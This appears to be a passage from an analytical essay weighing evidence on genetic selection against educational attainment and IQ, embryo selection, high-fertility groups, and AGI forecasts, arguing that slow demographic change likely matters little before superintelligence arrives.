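Kong and colleagues tested part of their method by building a weaker version of the score, which explained 2.52 per cent of the variation. The average on the weaker score fell more slowly, and the difference was almost exactly what their formula predicted. This gives some support to the assumption about family size, but the test covers only the step from 2.52 to 3.74 per cent, while the extrapolation continues to 30 per cent. It also doesn't test the assumption about IQ.

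That second assumption looks doubtful. The score explains about 6.4 per cent of the variation in IQ (3.8 / 15, squared). If it became eight times as powerful and its link to IQ grew in proportion, it would explain about 51 per cent, roughly the whole heritability of IQ in many estimates. The genes that affect education would then have to be almost the same as those that affect IQ. But education also depends on traits such as conscientiousness, and Kong and colleagues think their score reflects more than cognitive ability. The true figure seems more likely to lie somewhere between 0.04 and 0.3 than at the top of that range.

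### Britain and the United States

Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, used 8,827 white participants in an American survey, most of them born between 1920 and 1960. After correcting for the weakness of the polygenic score, they estimated that the genetic component of cognitive performance fell by 0.055 standard deviations in a generation. They multiplied this by the square root of the trait's heritability, which they took to be 0.51, to get the expected change in actual performance, and then converted it to IQ points:

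0.055 × √0.51 × 15 ≈ 0.59 points a generation

That is about 0.2 points a decade, close to the invented example and two-thirds of the popular figure. Hugh-Jones and Edwards say this figure "can only be considered a guess". Their margins of error were wide, and the calculation leaves out changes in the environment. They estimated larger changes for some health traits, including asthma and symptoms of depression, than for cognitive performance or education.

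Why Evolution Is True's *Natural selection reduces years of schooling among Americans* (2016) reports an earlier estimate, by a researcher named Beauchamp, that selection was shortening Americans' education by one to six weeks a generation. At that rate, losing a year of schooling would take between about nine and 52 generations. Americans' actual education rose by 6.2 years between 1876 and 1951.

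In the largest of these studies, *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people in Britain and compared the scores with how many children and siblings each person had. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health tended to have fewer children, and so did their parents. The effects were small, but they were typically several times as large in the poorest households as in the richest.

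Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory of family size. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also means losing more pay when taking time off to look after them. The lost pay matters more to people on low wages and to single parents, so within these groups, those who could earn a little more have fewer children. At higher incomes the two effects roughly cancel out. The later American study only partly supports this account. It found stronger selection among poorer and unmarried parents, but not among less educated ones.

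The British pattern also reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later. This fits the Icelandic result closely, because in both countries the overall trend depends on people who become parents very young. Teenage births have since become much rarer in rich countries, so the selection these studies found in people born before about 1975 may already be weaker. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui conclude that it is probably too early to tell whether natural selection is having an important effect on the averages of these traits.

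They are more concerned about inequality. Because selection is strongest among the poor, it widens the gap in average scores between the children of poor and rich households. Across their 33 scores, the correlation with income typically rose by about 16 per cent in one generation. A country's average could therefore stay almost the same while its elite grew more different from everyone else, which might matter more for who ends up in government.

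### A direction that has changed before

Rich men in England once left nearly twice as many children as the poorest, according to wills discussed in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*. The relationship between status and family size turned negative as countries industrialised. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that genetic predictors of schooling rose over the long run, the opposite of what happened in Iceland in the last century. It is hard to know which traits were being selected, since there were no schools for most of that time.

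The pattern can also differ between men and women in the same country. In the Icelandic data, education did not reduce the number of children men had, even though a high polygenic score did. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions for men and women, and cites similar patterns from the Nordic countries. Extending the recent trend for several centuries therefore requires assuming that a pattern that has already reversed once, and that differs between men and women, will hold steady.

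### Environments move test scores faster

Average IQ scores rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade, according to an analysis that Kong and colleagues cite. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, was ten times as fast as even the extrapolated genetic decline. The gene pool could not have changed nearly fast enough to cause it, and most explanations are environmental, such as longer schooling, better health and more practice at abstract problems.

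In Norway and several other rich countries, scores later stopped rising and then began to fall. The fall was far too fast for the genetic decline to explain, though some people took it as a sign that this decline had begun to outweigh the environmental gains. In Norway, the fall also appeared between older and younger brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have children can't explain why the younger ones did worse.

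Environmental change has raised or lowered scores by several points within a generation, while the estimated genetic effect is about half a point. A slight change in school quality could lower scores more by 2050 than all the selection in these studies, or raise them enough to hide the effect of selection completely. deCODE, the company that ran the Icelandic research, noted that education levels kept rising despite the selection.

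A highly heritable trait can still change a lot when everybody's food or schooling improves. About 80 per cent of the variation in height is associated with genetic differences, yet average height has changed enormously since industrialisation, as *Genetics and educational attainment* points out.

Polygenic scores also reflect more than a person's own biology. Parents who carry variants linked to education may read more to their children, which helps the children whether or not they inherit the variants. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui warn that such effects can make scores look more powerful than they are. They don't expect this to alter the link between scores and family size, so the genetic change would still be real. But some of the 3.8 IQ points associated with a higher score in Iceland probably came from the homes people grew up in.

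None of these results is evidence about why ethnic groups or nations differ in their average scores. Each study compared people within one population, and two groups could have very different averages for purely environmental reasons even if most of the variation inside each group were genetic. Polygenic scores can't settle the matter either, because they do not allow unbiased comparisons between people whose ancestors came from different continents. For that reason, *The Bell Curve Revisited*, which tested claims from a notorious book about intelligence and class, left out the book's claims about race.

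### The word "dysgenic"

Writers often call trends like Iceland's "dysgenic", meaning they make a population genetically worse. The word is the opposite of "eugenic" and is tied to the history of eugenics. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor or disabled, and Nazi Germany sterilised hundreds of thousands before it began to murder disabled people. Officials in both countries justified the sterilisations partly by claiming that the wrong people were having too many children.

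The word also implies a value judgement, though it looks like a measurement. In evolutionary biology, a variant that leads to more surviving children increases fitness, whatever anyone thinks of its other effects. Even if one accepts the judgement, the Icelandic evidence is mixed, because the average genetic risk of schizophrenia also fell, almost as fast as the education score. It is usually clearer to report how common a variant has become without using the word.

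### Groups that double every twenty years

Culture can change a population much faster than genes can, because parents can pass on a religion or way of life to nearly all of their children. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, are the usual example. According to Astral Codex Ten, they have about seven children per family, and their population doubles every 20 years.

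The Amish make up roughly 0.12 per cent of Americans. If a group starts at that share and doubles every 20 years while everyone else's numbers stay constant, the ratio of the group to everyone else after *t* years is

(0.0012 / 0.9988) × 2<sup>*t*/20</sup>

The table shows how much depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Share of the population after 74 years | Years until the group equals everyone else |
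|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.5% | about 195 |
| 30 years | 0.7% | about 290 |
| 40 years | 0.4% | about 390 |

Even at the fastest rate, the group would be a small minority in 2100, although its members could decide a close local election if they voted together. Most of the change in its share would come in the last few doublings, so it would be only about a ninth of the population 60 years before it equalled the rest of the population. Astral Codex Ten, relying on an article in the Daily Caller, estimates that this would happen around 2250, when the rest of the population would have grown to 430 million. It adds that Orthodox Jews would number about 100 million by then.

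The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that nothing about the group changes for two centuries. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks this very unlikely. In Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), he describes a paper that he and his colleagues published in *Demography* because people kept asking him about the Amish. He says a group can take over only if its children stay in it and have large families themselves, generation after generation.

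French Catholics in Quebec once had some of the largest families anywhere. Spears's co-author Michael Geruso comes from such a family. His grandmother was one of perhaps nine siblings, while Geruso has one brother and one child. In India, birth rates are falling among both Muslims and Hindus, in cities and in the countryside, though politicians have long warned that Muslims have more children than Hindus.

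Spears's two conditions fit into one inequality. If couples in the group have *n* children and a fraction *s* of those children stay, the group grows only if

(*n* / 2) × *s* > 1

provided that the children who stay grow up and have families of the same size. With seven children per couple, the group would keep growing even if 70 per cent of them left. With three, it would stop growing if a third left. People leaving is therefore a minor threat to the growth of the Amish for now, and a fall in family size is a much more serious one. If 10 per cent left, they would stop growing once the average fell to about 2.2 children.

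The group's size could itself cause such a fall. A few hundred thousand people can live by farming and small trades while the society around them runs the hospitals, builds the roads and defends the country. If the group grew to three hundred million, it would need its own doctors, engineers and soldiers, whose working lives would look more like those of other Americans.

The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, replied that one group with a strong enough culture would be sufficient. The argument has some force, because the world has thousands of religious communities, and those that fail to keep their children will make up less of the future population. Spears accepted that he couldn't rule it out. But a group would have to succeed for centuries, and past success is weak evidence that it will, since Quebec's Catholics had the same record in 1900.

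### Could high fertility spread through families?

A rebound might also come without any closed community. If people with a stronger desire for children have more of them and pass that desire on, the average family should eventually grow. The breeder's equation can roughly estimate how fast. Because family size is both the trait being selected and the measure of reproductive success, the selection differential is the average number of children multiplied by the square of its relative variation. With an average of 1.6 children and the earlier relative variation of 0.7, the differential is about 0.78 children.

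*Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate that genes account for about 15% of the variation in fertility. At that level, average fertility would rise by about 0.12 children per woman each generation. If nothing else changed, it would take roughly four generations, or more than a century, to rise from 1.6 to the 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

Many other influences on fertility also change. Spears estimates that the world average fell from five children per two adults in 1950 to 2.3 in 2025, a far larger drop than this genetic pressure could have offset. The resemblance between generations is also weak. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found a correlation of only 0.1 between how many children British people had and how many their parents had, even though that figure reflects upbringing as well as genes. High fertility clearly can run in families, but so far not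 strongly enough to stop the general decline.

Spears also points out that the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen below 1.9 in 26 countries and has never returned to two in any of them. Most of those countries fell below 1.9 only a few decades ago, too recently to rule out a slow rebound.

In July 2025, Spears cited United Nations projections that the world average will fall to two births per woman in 2064 and that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. If the average then settled at the American level of 1.6, he says, the population might shrink to about 2 billion over 300 years. He stresses that nobody knows what birth rates will be even ten or twenty years from now, and that the only secure claim is that the population will eventually shrink if the average stays below two.

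### Choosing embryos

Parents could change the genes of the next generation more quickly by choosing among embryos. In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and a laboratory can test a few cells from each, calculate a polygenic score and tell the parents which scores highest. Companies in the United States already sell predictions of this kind, including some for intelligence.

The likely gain depends on how well the score predicts and how many embryos there are to choose from. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, a score that combined predictors of IQ and education explained 12 per cent of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 25. A person one standard deviation higher on the score was about 0.35 standard deviations higher in ability. Embryos from the same couple vary less than unrelated people do, because they share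 the same parents, and the spread of their scores is about √½, or 0.71, of the population's. If the best of *n* embryos is on average *m* standard deviations above the middle of the group, the expected gain in IQ points is

15 × 0.35 × 0.71 × *m*

This is optimistic, because part of the 0.35 reflects the homes people grew up in, and embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home. The last column of the table assumes that home environment accounts for half of the 0.35.

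| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain | Gain if half the prediction reflects the home |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 points | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.7 points | 2.9 |

Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten adds little, and many couples have fewer than five that are healthy enough to use. The embryo with the highest score may also fail to implant, leaving the parents with their second choice. No trial has compared children chosen this way with others. A trial would take a long time, because the score predicts almost nothing in infancy and works best in early adulthood. A couple who picked an embryo in 2026 would have to wait until about 2050 for a good test of whether their choice had made the difference they paid for, and even then they could not know how their other embryos would have turned out.

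A gain of four points would still be larger for the couple than any change natural selection makes in several generations. The effect on a country depends on how many parents take part. No reliable public count exists of parents who choose embryos by predicted intelligence, but in most rich countries in vitro fertilisation accounts for only a few per cent of births. If 3 per cent of all children came from the best of five embryos, the national average would rise by about 0.13 points a generation. To cancel out the half-point fall in the earlier example, about 12 per cent of children would have to come from embryos chosen this way, or 24 per cent if half the prediction reflects the home environment.

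## Whether superintelligence arrives before demographic change matters

A loss of half an IQ point per generation becomes large only after many generations. According to the timescale argument, AI or genetic engineering will transform society while the loss is still small.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued briefly in *Existential Risks* that natural evolution is so slow that other developments would probably make any genetic decline in human intelligence moot. The paper catalogues ways humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. It lists "dysgenic" pressures among the "crunches", outcomes in which people survive but never develop much further. An advanced society may need many very able people, and if the able kept having fewer children for long enough, humans might evolve into a less clever and more fertile species, which Bostrom nicknamed *homo philoprogenitus*,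 or "lover of many offspring". But he noted that IQ scores had been rising for a century, and he thought parents would soon be able to choose genes for their children.

He has been right so far. Even at the commonly cited rate of 0.3 points a decade, the genetic decline since 2002 comes to about 0.7 points. In that time, AI went from playing chess to writing most of the code at one of the companies that build it.

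Scott Alexander argues this at more length in "Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries", on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that figure and suspects that societies are very sensitive to small changes in average intelligence. He still thinks it pointless to worry about 2100, which he calls "not a real year". He expects that by then AI will probably have changed the world beyond recognition, and that if it hasn't, genetic engineering for intelligence will have. He puts the chance that neither happens at 5 to 10 per cent.

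The argument depends on three claims. The first is that superintelligence will arrive within a century or so. The second is that, after it arrives, people's average traits will no longer limit how well anyone makes decisions. The third is that slow changes in the population before then will not affect whether it arrives, or on what terms. Someone could believe superintelligence is two years away and still reject the argument, because people might keep their votes afterwards and go on having children at different rates.

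### When the experts expect AGI

The best-documented forecasts are about AGI rather than superintelligence. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI scientists, executives, economists and policy researchers in April and May. It also surveyed superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

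The institute defined AGI as a system that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed.

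The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives only rough overall chances, because it combines the medians of separate answers.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2100 | 80% |

The headline date of 2050 is therefore a little misleading, because the experts' forecasts don't reach even odds until about 2057 once the chance that AGI doesn't come this century is included. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and a slightly earlier median year, 2047.

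A 20 per cent chance of no AGI by 2100 is at least twice Alexander's chance of no transformation, but the two numbers measure different things, because he also counted genetic engineering, and an AI could transform society while still falling short in one or two of the occupations the institute's definition covers. On average, the panel's experts also gave a 24 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as agriculture did, and an 11 per cent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans.

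AGI could also arrive well before superintelligence. If the gap lasted twenty years, slow demographic change would have another twenty years to act.

Some forecasters expect both much sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates in response to METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the group's forecasters now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They expect little delay between AI that can replace human AI researchers and AI that beats top experts at everything, because the first would help build the second. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

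Forecasts that move this fast are hard to rely on. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one forecaster's date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published the underlying model. The November revision rested largely on METR's heavily redacted report. The commentary that relays the new dates supports moving them earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small community where many people know one another. Even in that community, most people think the gravest dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

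Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

The institute's panel also seems to have underestimated AI progress. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

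This is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, though not necessarily in 2027. Todd's test covered predictions about the near future, and a forecaster whose dates for software tasks were six months too late might still be right about whether AI can do every office job by 2050. But who is right makes little difference to the timescale argument.

### What the wait would cost

Suppose the chance that the technology arrives is the same every year. If there is an even chance that it arrives within *m* years, the average wait is

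*m* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*m*

The average wait is longer than the median because a few of the possible waits are very long. Multiplying the average wait by the yearly genetic decline gives the expected loss before the technology arrives. The table uses two rates of decline, the popular figure of 0.3 IQ points a decade and the 0.04 points a decade that the Icelandic researchers' score implies without extrapolation.

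| Median wait from 2026 | Average wait | Expected loss at 0.3 points a decade | Expected loss at 0.04 points a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 years | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 24 years (to 2050) | 35 years | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 31 years (to 2057) | 45 years | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 74 years (to 2100) | 107 years | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The third row fits the panel best. It assumes a median wait of 31 years and a constant yearly chance of AGI arriving, which gives a 42 per cent chance of arrival by 2050, 58 per cent by 2065 and 81 per cent by 2100. These figures are very close to the experts' own. Alexander's estimate of a 5 to 10 per cent chance of reaching 2100 without a transformation implies a shorter median wait of about 17 to 22 years.

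A one-point loss is small. During the Flynn effect, environmental improvements raised average scores by that much every three or four years. Even with the highest of the usual estimates and a median date half a century later than the experts' headline year, the loss is three points, as the last row shows.

The wait could be much longer than average. With a median of 31 years, there is about an 11 per cent chance of waiting more than a century, by which time the loss could exceed three points. This estimate makes the crude assumption that the chance of superintelligence arriving is the same every year. Very long waits are less likely if each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, because the yearly chance then rises, but more likely if AI either succeeds soon or meets an obstacle that nobody can overcome. Bostrom's catalogue includes such an obstacle, which he calls "technological arrest".

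The figures also describe newborns, who are decades away from running governments or companies. A minister or company director who is 50 in 2050 was born in 2000, so her generation's genes are already fixed. Future birth rates and embryo selection couldn't much affect who fills such jobs until the 2070s. If AGI arrives by then, nearly all the people who will have to decide how to use it are already alive.

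### Voting after superintelligence

The timescale argument is much stronger for abilities than for values. An AI adviser could easily make up for a board being two points less able than its predecessors. It could forecast inflation and explain the forecast in simpler terms. But it couldn't tell the board how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation unless the board let it make that choice too.

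If people keep their votes, differences in fertility between people with different values could keep changing decisions after superintelligence arrives. The shift in values doesn't have to finish before AGI arrives, so it could matter even if it takes two centuries, which is much longer than any forecast of AGI.

To get a sense of how fast demographic change works, suppose a fifth of voters hold some view, perhaps a religious one, and marry one another. They have 2.4 children per couple and everyone else has 1.8. If all children keep their parents' view and a generation lasts 28 years, the group becomes a majority in about 135 years. If one child in ten drops the view each generation and nobody adopts it, it takes about 360 years. If a quarter drop it, the group's share never grows, because it loses all the extra children its higher birth rate produces.

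The result therefore depends more on how well parents pass on their values than on how many children they have. Superintelligence could make passing on values harder or easier. An AI tutor might lead a child to question her family's beliefs, while a strict community could give its children an AI that teaches only the community's doctrine. Medical progress might also slow generational change. If people lived to 150 in good health, many of today's adults could keep voting for another century, and new generations would make up a smaller share of the electorate.

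One reply is that whoever held power could prevent any drift they disliked. A legislature could write its most important principles into a constitution that is very hard to amend. It could pay other groups to have more children or require every school to teach certain values. A government with a superintelligent adviser would also foresee a change generations in advance and have plenty of time to act.

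This remedy would probably work, but it is risky. Voters in 2200 might think differently from voters in 2050 because some families had more children, or because they had heard better arguments. A government that tried to stop the first kind of change could easily stop the second as well. The remedy therefore raises the same concern as AI permanently fixing this century's moral beliefs in place.

Controlling this drift would also take an unusual amount of power. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, concludes that if evolution were leading somewhere terrible, people would need a "singleton" to change its course, meaning a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government. Without one, a country that restrained its own fastest-growing groups could still lose ground to a country that didn't, so each government could slow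 the drift at home but would have little control over it worldwide.

### Minds that can be copied

Human populations change slowly, partly because a couple can have at most about one child a year and the child needs roughly fifteen years to mature. People also have far fewer children than they could support, since evolution gave them a desire for sex and a fondness for children rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would eventually evolve such a wish, or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture might raise birth rates sooner. He gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

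Digital minds wouldn't have these limits. They could be AI systems or "uploads", which are computer emulations of particular human brains and don't yet exist. A copy of a digital mind would be an adult as soon as it started running, so Bostrom suggests that a population of digital minds could double in days or less.

One digital mind would become eight billion after 33 doublings. That would take about a month at one doubling a day, or less than eight months at one a week. A human group that doubled every 20 years would need 660 years. In practice, digital minds would run out of computers and electricity first. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could gain resources only in proportion to the square of time, while copying is exponential. With no limit on copying, average income would fall until most minds could only just afford to keep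 running, and a welfare system that guaranteed every copy an income would go bankrupt.

If digital minds could vote, a party could win an election by copying its digital supporters just before it. A democracy that let them vote would have to restrict copying or make all the copies of one mind share a single vote. It could instead let only humans vote, as most Americans would probably prefer, judging by the Blue Rose poll. Differences in human fertility would then still affect elections. But if digital minds did most of the work and vastly outnumbered people, elections might matter less and less, and denying digital minds the vote could be a serious injustice if they had interests of their own.

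Bostrom also describes how selection among digital minds could favour those who stop making their own decisions. Uploads start buying skills they used to have themselves. One rents a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally an "executive module" that studies her goals and manages her affairs for her. Those who insist on deciding for themselves are less efficient, and over time their rivals outcompete them. This resembles competition between firms, except that it acts on minds and could be much faster. Bostrom offers it as a possibility rather than a prediction. It depends on minds working well after being split into standard parts, and nobody knows whether they would.

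Human birth rates would therefore keep shaping decisions for centuries only if people kept the vote to themselves and could enforce that rule against AIs that might far outnumber them. This is possible, but it would require solving a much harder problem than differences in birth rates between groups.

### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Population decline might also delay superintelligence, because new ideas come from people and a smaller population should produce fewer of them. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the economist Charles Jones, shows that in standard growth models, living standards stop rising if the population shrinks for ever. The economist Robin Hanson worries that falling populations could nearly halt innovation until they stop falling.

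The reason is simple. If a population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year for ever, all the work its members will ever do comes to

1 / 0.005 = 200 years

of work at today's level. An invention that needs more work than that will never arrive. If the population held steady, it would only be a matter of time.

The same reasoning can be applied to the wait for AGI. Suppose the yearly chance of its arrival is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number shrinks at a steady rate *g*. A median wait of *m* years then becomes

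−ln(1 − *gm*) / *g*

If the number of researchers fell by 30 per cent between now and 2100, the annual rate of decline, *g*, would be about 0.5 per cent. A median wait for AGI of 24 years would become 25 and a half, but one of 74 years would become about 92. If the decline then continued for ever, AGI in the slower case would have about a one in seven chance of never arriving. Falling populations could therefore be an obstacle if AGI is very difficult to build, but would hardly matter if it is close.

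Alexander also considers a 30 per cent fall in population and thinks other causes will affect innovation far more. He points out that the century after 1820 produced railways, electricity and aeroplanes with 10 to 20 per cent of today's population. Science has since become harder as researchers have used up the easier discoveries, and he guesses that it takes about ten times as many researchers each century to keep up the same pace. If the number of researchers didn't grow, innovation in 2100 would be at 10 per cent of its present rate, and a 30 per cent fall in population would only reduce this to 7 per cent. He admits these numbers are probably far off.

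His guess is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. If science slows to a tenth of its present speed, a transformation before 2100 is less certain than his 5 to 10 per cent suggests. He could reply that AI is an exception, and recent evidence supports this. Progress in AI has been speeding up, and AI companies increasingly rely on computers, money and AI itself rather than on hiring more people. Once AI can do research, the number of human researchers should matter much less.

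A shrinking workforce might bring AGI forward. When workers are scarce, employers will pay more for machines to replace them, and Alexander notes that some historians credit Britain's high wages with starting the Industrial Revolution. People could reasonably expect labour shortages first and mass unemployment caused by machines later, though Alexander finds it odd to worry about both and says people have to choose. Japan, whose population he expects to fall from 125 million to 70 million by 2100, might be short of nurses in 2035 and have more robot nurses than it needs in 2060.

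The countries that lead in AI won't all shrink. In the projections Alexander uses, the United States grows from 330 million people to 430 million by 2100, mainly through immigration, while China falls from 1.4 billion to 800 million. The world's population should keep growing for most of the century.

### A long pause in AI

Governments could delay superintelligence much more than falling birth rates are likely to. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The AI Futures forecasters would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton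 warned that legislators had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Bostrom recognized in 2002 that his argument depended on the pace of progress. If technological and economic progress slowed substantially, he wrote, people would have to look more closely at the risks he called crunches, which included genetic decline.

At 0.3 IQ points a decade, genetic decline would total 0.3 points over a ten-year pause in AI development and 1.5 over a fifty-year pause. Paul Christiano wants a pause until researchers are much better at making AI safe. If ten years of research lowered the odds of an AI takeover even slightly, that would be well worth the loss of 0.3 points. Genetic decline is therefore not a serious argument against a pause, though a pause could be a mistake for other reasons, such as the cures it would delay or the rivals who might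 ignore it.

Bostrom's warning also concerned a slowdown in technology generally, and a pause in AI would be much narrower. Laboratories could keep working on genetics and medicine, so Alexander's second transformation, through genetic engineering, could still happen. Parents might use it to reverse the decline long before the pause ended. Natural trends would continue undisturbed only if governments stopped both AI and genetic engineering for several generations.

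After two centuries, however, the loss could reach six points, and the Amish would be about as numerous as all other Americans combined if they really did keep doubling every 20 years. An AI pause that long would also depend on the descendants of the people who agreed to it. The pause might become more popular over time, because groups that distrust technology tend to have large families. Bostrom's catalogue includes a more extreme version, in which a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and stops progress for good. But a ban on AI would have to survive dozens of elections before then, and it could end if a single major power defected.

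### The electorate at the time

Demographic change could matter even over a short period if voters made permanent decisions when superintelligence arrived. They might decide whether an AI may hold authority, who owns it and whether people can later take back what they gave away. The opinions of people voting at that time would then count far more than anyone else's, which is probably the best reason to care about the make-up of the population before superintelligence arrives.

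This is a weak reason to care about future births, though, because everyone who will be old enough to vote in 2044 has already been born. If the fastest forecasts for superintelligence are right, today's electorate is the one that matters. Migration, turnout and changes in who can vote can all alter an electorate within a few years, and so can a persuasive campaign, especially if an AI does the persuading.

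Past birth rates have a more noticeable effect through the age of voters. Decades of low fertility have left rich countries with unusually old electorates, and older people may want different things from AI. They have less time to wait for new medical treatments, so they might vote to speed up AI development. But many also live on pensions and savings and would struggle to recover financially if something went wrong, so they might vote for caution. It is unclear which concern would influence their votes more.

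If the transition comes late, the relative populations of countries could matter too. China now has more than four people for every American, but on Alexander's projections it will have fewer than two by 2100. This shift might affect what each country could demand in a treaty on superintelligence, though computing power would probably have a larger effect.

### The dysgenics objection to longtermism

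Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that how we should act depends almost entirely on the expected effects of our actions on people thousands or millions of years from now. In *The dysgenics objection to longtermism* (2024), the philosopher Bouke de Vries argues that longtermists have ignored evidence of genetic decline.

Strong longtermism assumes that future people matter as much as we do, that they will probably vastly outnumber us, and that we can act now to benefit many of them. De Vries thinks the last two assumptions are too optimistic, and perhaps the first as well, because he believes post-industrial societies are becoming less intelligent. He attributes this decline to more intelligent people having fewer children and to a build-up of harmful mutations. A less capable civilisation might never spread beyond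 Earth or support enormous numbers of people, and its later members might not carry out the plans we made for them.

Mutation is a separate mechanism from differential fertility. Every child is born with some new mutations, and most of those that have any effect are harmful. In the past, many people with the worst mutations died before having children, but medicine now saves these people. In 2016 the geneticist Michael Lynch estimated that this could reduce people's physical and mental performance by about 1 per cent a generation. He derived the figure from a theory of how mutations accumulate, not from measurements of performance, so it is much less certain than the Icelandic figure.

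The timescale argument directly answers de Vries's objection, which holds only if the decline continues for centuries without AI that can do the thinking or parents who use genetic technology to reverse it. De Vries also counts artificial agents we create as our descendants if their moral status is at least as high as ours. A future filled with such agents could have an enormous and very intelligent population, whatever happened to human genes.

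De Vries could answer that longtermists shouldn't dismiss a small probability, since they often argue that a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole future deserves great effort. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive this century. This is a fair point and a good reason for somebody to keep measuring the trend.

But a slow danger also leaves more time to correct it. If AGI had not arrived by 2150, a genetic loss of 0.3 points a decade would total a little under four points. Unlike people who had permanently lost control to an AI in 2030, people worried about this loss could still act, and they would have better technology than we do.
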